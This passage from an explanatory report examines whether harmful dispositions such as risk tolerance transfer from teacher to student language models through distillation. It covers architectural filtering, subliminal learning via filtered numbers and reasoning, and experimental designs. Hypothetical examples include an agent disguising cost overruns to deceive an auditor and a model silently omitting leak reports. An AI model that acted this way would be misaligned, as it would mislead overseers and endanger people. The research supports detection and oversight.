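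A model needs to make these adjustments only when someone might get hurt, so its state has to hold little more than that fact. The preference is stored in the weights, which the memory bound doesn't limit. Researchers have reproduced some traits by adding a single vector to a model's internal states. Almost any language model that can recognise a dangerous situation can therefore represent a preference about what to do in it.

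Real attitudes to risk are more complicated. A model may weigh how likely a harm is, who would suffer it and how much it would cost to prevent. A competent agent at a chemical plant has to understand all three, so a developer can't exclude that understanding without making the agent worse at its job.

### A teacher that reasons in hidden states

The argument for filtering is most plausible when the teacher reasons in hidden states and the student has to reason in text. Sheffield and colleagues discuss one such teacher, the full-bandwidth transformer, which can pass hidden information from token to token throughout a long text. If such a teacher computed silently for a million consecutive steps before answering, an ordinary transformer student would have to write out intermediate results to do the same, and people could read them. The largest Gemma 3 transformer, for example, can do at most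 about 11,700 steps between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this kind of system, which can do a lot of serial reasoning but very little of it without readable text.

An architecture that limits how much the student can compute without writing it down would prevent some harmful behaviour from staying hidden. Suppose the teacher can work out in its hidden states how to disguise a cost overrun across 50 invoices. If every case needs a long new calculation, the student must either write the calculation down or fail. This makes an attempt to deceive the auditor easier to catch, but it doesn't remove the student's willingness to try.

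A disposition that becomes simpler in distillation may not become easier to see. A teacher might deliberate at length about whether to report small leaks and nearly always decide against it. A student trained on the finished reports, which would rarely mention small leaks, would learn to leave them out without deliberating, so its chain of thought would contain nothing suspicious. The student would still have acquired the disposition, though probably in a cruder form that may miss the rare cases in which the teacher would have reported a leak.

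Some of the skills that worry Sheffield and colleagues are ones a student could not have learned while people were monitoring its outputs. The teacher had already developed such a skill in its hidden states, so monitoring the student's training would come too late to catch it.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' measure, a student's tokens don't count as readable reasoning if the developer trained them to encode the teacher's hidden states, even if they look like ordinary words. The teacher's ordinary text still counts as readable natural language if its hidden channel developed while the teacher was learning to predict human text, but it may not if the developer added the channel later and optimised it for other purposes. Sheffield and colleagues consider this distinction less important than the disclosure they ask for.

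Overseers may also be able to inspect some hidden reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* concludes that DiffusionGemma, a diffusion-based member of the Gemma family, keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary written chain of thought. Overseers could examine a teacher like this directly instead of relying on the student's architecture.

### Can a student learn what its architecture lacks?

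An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some ways of generalising from examples over others. Of all the teacher's traits, this is the most likely to depend on components that the student lacks. In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) tested whether distillation could transfer it anyway.

In one experiment, Abnar and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on digits that were a different size or had moved. A CNN applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so it can recognise a digit that has moved. An MLP has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn each position separately. The distilled students also saw only ordinary digits in training, and learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

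| Student | Teacher | Ordinary digits (%) | Resized digits (%) | Moved digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | None | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| MLP | None | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
| MLP | MLP | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP | CNN | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| CNN | MLP | 99.0 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

The MLP with a CNN teacher recognised 51.0% of the moved digits, compared with 39.5% for the MLP with an MLP teacher. So the student learned part of a behaviour that came from the teacher's architecture, although its own architecture did not have that behaviour built in and none of the training images had been moved. The effect was incomplete, since the CNN teacher could recognise nearly all of the moved digits.

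The last row is more encouraging for a developer who hopes to filter out dispositions. Untaught MLPs recognised only 37.3% of the moved digits, but the CNN with an MLP teacher recognised 97.6%. Its architecture kept out almost all of the teacher's weakness, probably because a CNN strongly favours treating a digit the same way wherever it appears in the image, and because it was never trained on the teacher's outputs for moved digits. An approved architecture could protect a student in the same way if it strongly favoured caution about people's safety, but no known form of computation does.

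In the other experiment, a model had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, for example after "The keys to the cabinet". The teacher was an LSTM, an older recurrent network that carries a state from word to word and handles this task better than a transformer. Abnar and colleagues also tried two transformers that were more like the LSTM. One could look only at earlier words, and the other also reused the same weights in every layer.

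| Student | No teacher (%) | Teacher of the same design (%) | LSTM teacher (%) | Share of the gap to the LSTM closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 24% |
| Earlier words only | 96.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 62% |
| Earlier words, shared weights | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 73% |

The last column compares each untaught student with an untaught LSTM, which scored 97.7%. Students whose architectures more closely resembled the teacher's acquired a larger share of the teacher's advantage. This suggests that architecture can reduce transfer without preventing it. The shares are rough because the gaps were only 0.8 to 2.3 points and each result averages four training runs.

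In this task, giving the student a different architecture did not keep out the teacher's weakness. An LSTM taught by a transformer scored 96.8%, more than a third of the way down from its score without a teacher to the transformer's score.

A student can also acquire its teacher's way of generalising without becoming more capable overall. In a version of the experiment where the models predicted every word, a transformer taught by a small LSTM had a worse perplexity than an untaught transformer (59.1 compared with 57.5) but got more of the verb forms right (93.2% compared with 91.9%). The percentages give equal weight to sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns like "cabinet". In the singular-or-plural experiment, Abnar and colleagues also found that the student's mistakes were more like those of its LSTM teacher than those of an untaught transformer.

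These experiments are good evidence that a teacher's probabilities can pass on more than the answers they seem to be about. Grammar and digit recognition are not dispositions in the sense used here, but the experiments concern what a model does when its training examples leave several options open. An attitude to risk might appear in a new situation in the same way.

### Students often differ from their teachers anyway

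If a student with a different architecture fails to acquire a trait, the architecture may not be the reason, because students often differ from their teachers even when they share an architecture. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network with the same architecture (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021). The two networks gave the same prediction for fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. With a teacher made of five networks and the best training method, agreement reached 86%.

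Much of this agreement was not specific to the teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate an independent teacher, and those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Two good classifiers will agree on many images because both are right. A study of dispositions needs a similar control, since two sensible models will also agree on many decisions even if neither learned from the other.

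The main problem was optimisation. In a simpler experiment, a small student network had the same architecture as its teacher, so some setting of its weights would have matched the teacher exactly. Yet it agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83% after 5,000.

Copying some of the teacher's final weights could solve this. Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of those weights and random ones. The student still matched the teacher poorly when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% at 37.5%. This is another reason to be careful with converted models, which inherit most of their weights from a trained teacher.

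By contrast, starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference. Agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for a student with its own random weights. But this experiment measured agreement on the task the student was learning, so it doesn't settle whether shared starting weights help a trait pass from teacher to student through unrelated data.

### Mistakes can cross more readily than correct answers

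Students sometimes learn something specific to their teacher, which may include many of its mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. They compared each student with two controls. One had no teacher, and the other trained on targets that contained no information because they gave every option the same probability.

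The effect was clear in a small transformer that learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Compared with the controls, the student agreed with its teacher about 10 percentage points more often where the teacher was wrong, but just over 2 points more often where the teacher was right. A student half as wide as the teacher showed the same pattern, with increases of 6.3 and 1.9 points.

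Part of this difference is probably due to how much room agreement had to rise. Models trained on the same text already agree on most of the easy characters, so agreement on the teacher's correct answers can't rise much.

The training loss also helps explain it. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the teacher's probabilities a weight of $\alpha$ and the correct answers a weight of $1 - \alpha$. For a wrong option $k$, the slope of the loss is

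$$q_k - \alpha p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the student's probability and $p_k$ the teacher's. Training raises the student's probability for the wrong option until it reaches $\alpha p_k$. If the teacher gives that option 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the student's target is 0.36. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it is only 0.04. Where the teacher is confident and correct, its probabilities mostly repeat the answer the student already has. The teacher contributes something new where it departs from the correct answers, which includes useful uncertainty as well as mistakes.

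The image experiments fit this explanation. One teacher had almost memorised its training images, and its students' agreement with its mistakes rose by only about 0.2 points. The researchers trained another teacher on randomly altered images, which made it more accurate on new images but less certain about its training data. Its students' agreement with its mistakes rose by about 12 points. Language teachers are probably more like the second teacher, since even a very good model can't predict most text with certainty.

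Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a mistake. They trained a teacher on a version of the Shakespeare text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then counted how models completed "th" in test prompts:

| Model | Completed as "tha" | Completed as "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the planted mistake | 454 | 285 |
| Untaught model | 106 | 665 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
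| Student, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

The untaught model presumably wrote "tha" at the start of words such as "that". The student whose loss put the most weight on the teacher's probabilities copied nearly all of the planted mistake, even though the correct spelling still counted for a tenth of that loss.

These results are evidence that a training signal can carry a teacher's peculiarities, at least when it includes the teacher's probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of architecture, because the students in the main experiments had the same architecture and starting weights as their teachers, and the half-width student was still a transformer. A spelling mistake is also far simpler than an attitude to risk, and the student saw it very often.

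Tang and Yen's two copies of Qwen3-32B, one harm-accepting and one harm-avoiding, did about equally well on exams, so a model can have the skill without the disposition. This offers some support for the remaining premise, that capability doesn't depend on the same things as the disposition. But the student learns from one teacher at a time, and that teacher's probabilities reflect both its skill and its disposition.

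### A test that isolates architecture

To find out what an architecture keeps out, researchers need a measure of how much of a disposition crosses. The transfer ratio divides the student's shift in a trait by the teacher's. The shifts are easiest to interpret if the researchers start with two teachers, equally capable but with different dispositions, and train a separate student on each:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{risky}} - S_{\text{benign}}}{T_{\text{risky}} - T_{\text{benign}}}$$

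Here $T$ is how often each teacher accepts a risk to people, and $S$ is the same measure for its student. A ratio of 0 means the student's choices don't depend on which teacher it had, and a ratio of 1 means the full difference between the teachers passed to their students.

The researchers then compare the ratio between students with the teacher's architecture and students with a different one. All the students should be similar in size, start from fresh weights, use the same tokenizer and training prompts, and gain the same amount of capability from their teachers. A third student of each architecture trains without a teacher, so the researchers can measure this gain and detect any change caused by the extra training alone.

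Comparison with a student that has no teacher matters because distillation can raise accuracy even when the targets contain no information. In one of Mason-Williams and colleagues' speech-recognition tests, accuracy was 87.0% with ordinary training, at most 88.7% with distillation, and 89.2% with uninformative targets. An improvement after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student learned anything from its teacher. The student's size also matters, because wider students acquired much more of their teacher's errors. As Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the extra agreement with the teacher grew more than fivefold on wrong answers and about 2.4 times on correct ones.

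Suppose the experiment gives the following results. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of scenarios in which the model accepts a risk to people.

| Model | Risk-tolerant teacher | Benign teacher | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 70 | 30 | |
| Student with the same architecture | 50 | 30 | 28 |
| Student with a different architecture | 38 | 30 | 29 |

The teachers differ by 40 points. Students with the same architecture as their teachers differ by 20, a transfer ratio of 0.5, and students with a different architecture differ by 8, a ratio of 0.2. Half of the disposition did not transfer even when the architecture stayed the same, so changing the architecture accounts only for the further drop from 0.5 to 0.2. A study that tested only the different architecture might wrongly report that it had blocked 80% of the disposition.

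Even that conclusion depends on the two groups of students being equally capable. Suppose the same-architecture students had gained 15 points on an exam and the others only 6. The researchers should then measure the same-architecture students at an earlier stage of training, when they had also gained 6 points. If those students differed by only 8 points in their attitude to risk at that stage, their transfer ratio would also be 0.2. The different architecture would then have slowed all learning without filtering out the disposition in particular.

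The experiment also needs to be fairly large. With 500 independent scenarios per student, the drop of 0.3 in the transfer ratio would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5, which is enough to detect an effect but not to tell whether it is large. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, so the researchers would need several students of each kind.

A transfer ratio close to 0 could be misleading if the student doesn't understand the scenarios. It would then choose almost at random no matter which teacher it learned from, and the architecture would seem to be excellent at filtering out the disposition. The researchers can check for this by asking each student which option puts someone in danger before asking it to choose.

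The pretrained Pythia and Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues compared would be convenient students for a cheaper version of the test, because they come in similar sizes, were trained on the same text and share a tokenizer. Both teachers could come from a larger Pythia model, so that neither student would share their weights. But these models are small and fairly old and might struggle with realistic decisions about risk, so the researchers might have to start with a simpler preference.

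The result might also depend heavily on the training recipe. With the same architecture each time and the untaught model as the baseline, the transfer ratio for the planted spelling mistake was about 0.95 when the teacher's probabilities had a weight of 0.9, 0.27 at 0.5, and almost exactly 0 at 0.1. A developer who found that a different architecture kept out a disposition under one recipe would have to test that architecture again before relying on it under another.

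## Why do hidden traits pass between models that share starting weights?

The planted spelling mistake was easy to find in the teacher's outputs, but a hidden trait is harder to find in the company's 100,000 answers, which contain nothing about risk to people. A student can still acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when teacher and student began as the same model, so an overseer has reason to ask where an approved student's weights came from.

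### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy was never given the instruction about owls, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

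A revised version of the study appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote computer code instead of numbers.

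Cloud and colleagues found that more worrying traits passed too. When a teacher had become broadly misaligned through earlier fine-tuning, students trained on numbers it generated gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only harmless-looking reasoning that led to a correct answer. Students still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. A company that keeps only its teacher's correct worked solutions is filtering in much the same way.

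The researchers read many of the examples themselves and asked language models to look for signs of the trait. Neither approach reliably found any.

The trait usually did not pass when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. If the numbers had contained a subtle reference to owls, a Qwen student should have been able to learn from it too. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the data contained patterns specific to one model.

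The same effect appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits after training only on images that were not digits, using the teacher's outputs other than its scores for the ten digits.

### Why one step can't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. The core of it takes only a few lines.

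Let the student start with the weights $\theta$, and let the teacher have the weights $\theta + D$, where $D$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, the matrix $J(x)$ records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. Since $D$ is small, the teacher's output is approximately

$$f_T(x) \approx f_0(x) + J(x)\,D$$

where $f_0$ is the output of the shared starting model. The student now takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With a learning rate $\eta$, and averaging over the training inputs, its weights change by

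$$\Delta = \eta \, \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\, D$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with $D$:

$$D^\top \Delta = \eta \, \mathbb{E}[D^\top J^\top J D] = \eta \, \mathbb{E}\,\|J D\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher whenever $D$ affects the outputs for the training inputs, whatever those inputs are about. Matching probabilities instead of raw outputs puts an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the product still can't be negative.

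Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small step that reduced some loss $L$, such as one that is high when the model fails to choose owls. Then $D$ points down the slope of $L$, so a student that moves in the direction of $D$ also reduces $L$.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how a hidden trait can pass from teacher to student. The model's score for a certain number is $a + b$, and its score for owls is $a$. Teacher and student both start with both weights at zero. The teacher is then given a preference for owls by raising $a$ to 0.4, which also raises its number score to 0.4. The student is trained only to match that number score. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step raises both of its weights by 0.2. Its number score now equals the teacher's, and its owl score is 0.2, half the teacher's, although its training included nothing about owls.

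Another model might compute its number score as $c + d$ and its owl score as $-c$. The same training would lower its owl score to −0.2, reducing its preference for owls.

The theorem doesn't cover a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's. $D$ is a list of changes to the teacher's weights, so if the student has a different number of weights, the inner product of $D$ with the student's step is undefined. If the two models are the same size but had different random starts, one can calculate the product, but it means little, because the hundredth weight in one model does a different job from the hundredth weight in the other. The models also start too far apart for the approximation to hold. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect traits to pass between unrelated models, though it doesn't rule it out.

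Even for identical models, the theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes many. It also doesn't predict the size of the effect. And it doesn't literally apply to the main owl experiment, where the teacher got its preference from an instruction and had the same weights as the student, so $D$ is zero.

### Is a converted model a close enough relative?

Suppose a developer converts a transformer into a state-space hybrid, and the two models share a large majority of their starting weights despite their different architectures. Someone else fine-tunes the original transformer until it tolerates risk, and the hybrid then trains on harmless-looking text from the fine-tuned transformer. Under the hypothetical rule, the roles might be reversed. A company could convert a transformer it already has into its unfamiliar teacher, and later use the same transformer as the approved student.

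The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the two models use the copied weights in different computations. But the same algebra gives a condition for when its conclusion would still hold. Suppose the fine-tuning changed only weights that the hybrid had copied. To cancel out general differences between the models, compare the hybrid's step with the step it would take if the original transformer were its teacher. The inner product of this difference with $D$ is

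$$\eta \, \mathbb{E}\big[(J_S D)^\top (J_T D)\big]$$

Here $J_T D$ is the effect of the change $D$ on the transformer's outputs, and $J_S D$ is the effect the same change would have on the hybrid's outputs. If the two effects differ by less than the size of $J_T D$ on every training input, the product must be positive. A conversion that preserves the model's outputs doesn't necessarily preserve how they respond to $D$, but a developer could check this by adding $D$ to the hybrid's copied weights and measuring how its outputs change.

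The experiment would be simple, but the main studies of subliminal learning have used ordinary transformers and small classifiers instead of converted models. The nearest evidence comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which used small Pythia transformers that had been pretrained several times on the same text, with different initial random weights, a different text order, or both. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on those sequences with many different settings. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student and the typical size of the increase when it did.

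| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control (%) | Median increase in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of the text only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Shared weights therefore help a great deal in Pythia but aren't necessary. The initial random weights still mattered even after each model was fully pretrained. Stanton and colleagues had found that the initial weights made no difference to how well a student matched its teacher on the task it was learning, so they may matter mainly for what the student picks up beyond that task.

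A converted model should be more similar to its original than two Pythia models with the same random start are to each other, because it inherits trained weights and then changes for a much shorter time. Its attention layers are different, though, which wasn't true of any Pythia pair. Some traits would therefore probably pass, but their strength is hard to guess. One reason for caution is that in the OLMo models Tang and colleagues tested, sharing only the initial weights had no more effect than sharing only the pretraining text. The median increase was 9.6 points within the same model, 2.1 with only the initial weights in common, and 3.4 with only the pretraining text in common.

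Preferences also passed to the student through on-policy distillation on ordinary text, which took fewer training steps than learning from the teacher's numbers. A few hundred different text samples, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 samples.

### What carries the trait?

There are three main explanations, which are partly compatible. One is token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its internal vectors have entries, so the model can't adjust every token's score independently. Raising the score for "owl" may also raise the score for "087", so a teacher that prefers owls would write "087" more often. A student that learns to write "087" more often would then also raise its score for "owl".

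Schrodi and colleagues later found that subliminal learning persisted when they trained students only on tokens without this coupling. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Ignoring those positions in training largely removed the effect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this explanation. It estimated how much each training token influenced the student's preference, and the most influential tokens were mostly divergence tokens. Training on the most influential tokens that weren't divergence tokens did not reproduce the effect. Divergence tokens explained less of the effect in OLMo.

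Neither explanation covers what changes inside the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal states. They measured the average shift that an instruction to love cats caused in a model's internal states. When they added this shift to a model without the instruction, the data it produced passed on the preference. Removing the shift from a model with the instruction eliminated nearly all of the effect. The students had learned a closely matching shift, and undoing it removed more than half of their new preference.

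This account would also explain why the theorem seems to apply to teachers whose preference came from an instruction. Adding the same vector to a model's internal states at every token is equivalent to a small change in its weights, so the teacher behaves as if it had a non-zero $D$.

Blank and colleagues found that the vectors helped predict which preferences would pass. Of the 16 animals they tested, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors strongly affected the original model. For four animals the vector had no effect, and none of those preferences passed. Students learned even random vectors from teachers that had them, but without any recognisable change in preferences. But when Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison in Pythia, the strength of the vector predicted nothing beyond what the teacher's own preference already did.

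Blank and colleagues also used the vectors to study why traits pass weakly between different models. They extracted vectors for ten traits, including animal preferences and emotions, from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then tested whether adding a model's own vector for a trait improved its predictions of text biased towards that trait. It did when the same model had generated the text. But adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. Training an OLMo student on those numbers would not push it towards the trait, and might push it slightly away, as happened with the toy model whose preference for owls fell. Between two versions of OLMo from the same family, adding the vectors did improve each model's predictions of the other's text.

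The test is indirect, because Blank and colleagues scored existing text and didn't train students across models. But it does suggest checking whether a steering vector from the original transformer keeps its meaning in a converted model. It might, since the usual conversions train the new layers to reproduce the old hidden states.

The signal may sometimes be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased Pythia teacher began its replies with each number. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any other pattern. The new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work with chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to vary between models.

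### A preference, or only a topic?

Most experiments use teachers that love something, so they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that is merely more likely to bring up the subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also used teachers that hated something. When asked which animal it loved, their Qwen model named a cat 8% of the time before training. The rate was 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 39% for students of a teacher that hated them.

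The teacher's attitude did pass to its students for some subjects. They named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% of the time when the teacher hated it.

This matters for attitudes to risk, since a reckless model and a cautious one may both represent danger to people. If mainly the topic passes, students of both might mention danger more often and still make the same decisions. Cloud and colleagues' misaligned students show that more than a topic can pass, but models may represent misalignment differently from caution. To settle the question, a study of risk tolerance would need teachers with opposite attitudes, like Tang and Yen's two copies of Qwen3-32B.

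### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most experiments with openly available models fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their width, called the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

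Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer of traits rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended heavily on context. Qwen normally receives a short opening instruction that tells it its name, and the students trained with this instruction. In one experiment, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same instruction, 19.9% when the instruction called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no instruction. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. Switching off the student's new weights only while it processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on a trait.

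The finding about rank now looks doubtful. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that the best learning rate depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the rise at low ranks disappeared and the effect only weakened as the rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

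Feng and colleagues agree that full fine-tuning blocks the effect with this much data, but they deny that LoRA is responsible, because other ways of constraining the student also helped the preference transfer. With 10,000 examples, students at rank 256 barely acquired the preference, but penalizing large weight changes made the effect about as strong as at rank 8. A student with many free weights can probably fit the numbers through many small, unrelated adjustments, whereas a constrained student has to fit them all with one simple change, and adopting the teacher's preference may be that change.

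Adding more distinct examples also strengthened the effect, but repeating the same examples did not. A fully fine-tuned student needed orders of magnitude more data than a student trained at rank 2. This makes the failures of full fine-tuning less reassuring, because companies distil on far more than 10,000 examples. Tang and colleagues also observed full fine-tuning pass a trait in a small Pythia model, using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought would not work.

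For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherent text. This is a good test of whether transfer is possible, but it probably overstates how much transfer a developer who picks settings for other reasons would see. Transfer also still depended on context in their results.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), an independent replication, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found a smaller one in Gemma3-4B. In one of the largest effects in Qwen, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But students of teachers with a strong preference for elephants, dogs or tigers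 became slightly less likely to name those animals. Preferences also passed through sequences of chess moves, though generally less strongly.

Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any preference or task, so van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable. But they trained it only at rank 8, and a different learning rate might have changed the result. A null result in one study may also not hold in another, since Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama-3.1-8B but Blank and colleagues did.

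### Ordinary sentences and long chains

Number sequences are unusual training data, so it matters whether the effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, many times each. Another model checked that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or related words, so the teacher could choose only the wording.

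A student trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and four points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant. Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

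The company's teacher makes similar wording choices in its 100,000 answers. An inspector who checked that every answer was correct and harmless would be checking what Gisler and colleagues held fixed. However, their teacher and student were again copies of the same model, so the result provides little evidence about a teacher unrelated to the student.

A trait can weaken but still persist after passing through several models before reaching the one a developer deploys. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write numbers. They trained a fresh copy on those numbers, had it write new ones for the next copy, and continued through ten students. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. Across three chains, the rate was 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth, with most of the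 total loss occurring between the teacher and the first students. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

A behavioural test in the wrong context would also have missed the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's usual opening instruction, none of the tenth students' 180 answers mentioned owls. But the students' internal states were shifted in the same direction as those of the first model in each chain. Adding a tenth student's shift to the untrained model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the opening instruction.

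Traits may persist longer in these chains than in most others. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the number filter. In another chain, the starting model answered mostly in words, so the filter removed almost all of its output, and the trait disappeared immediately. Every student also began as a fresh copy of the same base model, so the teacher and student at each step shared starting weights, as the theorem requires.

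## Do dispositions cross from one model family to another?

An approved transformer would probably share no starting weights with the unfamiliar model that teaches it, but this may protect it less than the experiments with number sequences suggest. The company's teacher would write worked solutions, which seem to carry a disposition between families much better than numbers do. In a separate test with numbers, Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on OLMo teachers' output and OLMo students on Qwen teachers' output, and preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction.

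### Two teachers answer the same questions

Tang and Yen gave 16,364 STEM questions to four models: the original Qwen3-32B, their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies of it, and another copy they had trained on neutral habits such as recording distances in metres. They kept the 6,943 questions that all four models answered correctly at least once. They then built three training sets, one each from the answers of the original model, the harm-accepting copy and the harm-avoiding copy, with one correct answer per question.

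This filter is stricter than a company's usual check for correctness. The three sets covered the same questions, and every answer had passed the check, so neither topic nor accuracy could explain a later difference between students. None of the text contained a harmful request or a refusal.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Tang and Yen fine-tuned a fresh copy of each student on each training set, then tested it on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between its operational goal and people's safety. The table shows the percentage of the time each student avoided the harm.

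| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |

The gaps come from unrounded figures. The two teachers differed by 31.4 points on the same benchmark, so the transfer ratio is 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.75 for Granite and 0.48 for Ministral.

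These ratios make sense only if teachers and students were tested in the same way. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 34.9% of scenarios when prompted to reason step by step, but in only 16.8% when prompted for just an answer. Tang and Yen say that their main ManagerBench runs used step-by-step reasoning. They don't specify this for the teachers, but the teachers' scores are among the main results, so the conditions probably match.

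The table also reports one training run per student. For Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, that run had the largest gap of Tang and Yen's three runs. The average gap over all three was 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite, which lowers the ratios to 0.74 and 0.62. The harm-avoiding teacher's student was still significantly more cautious in every run.

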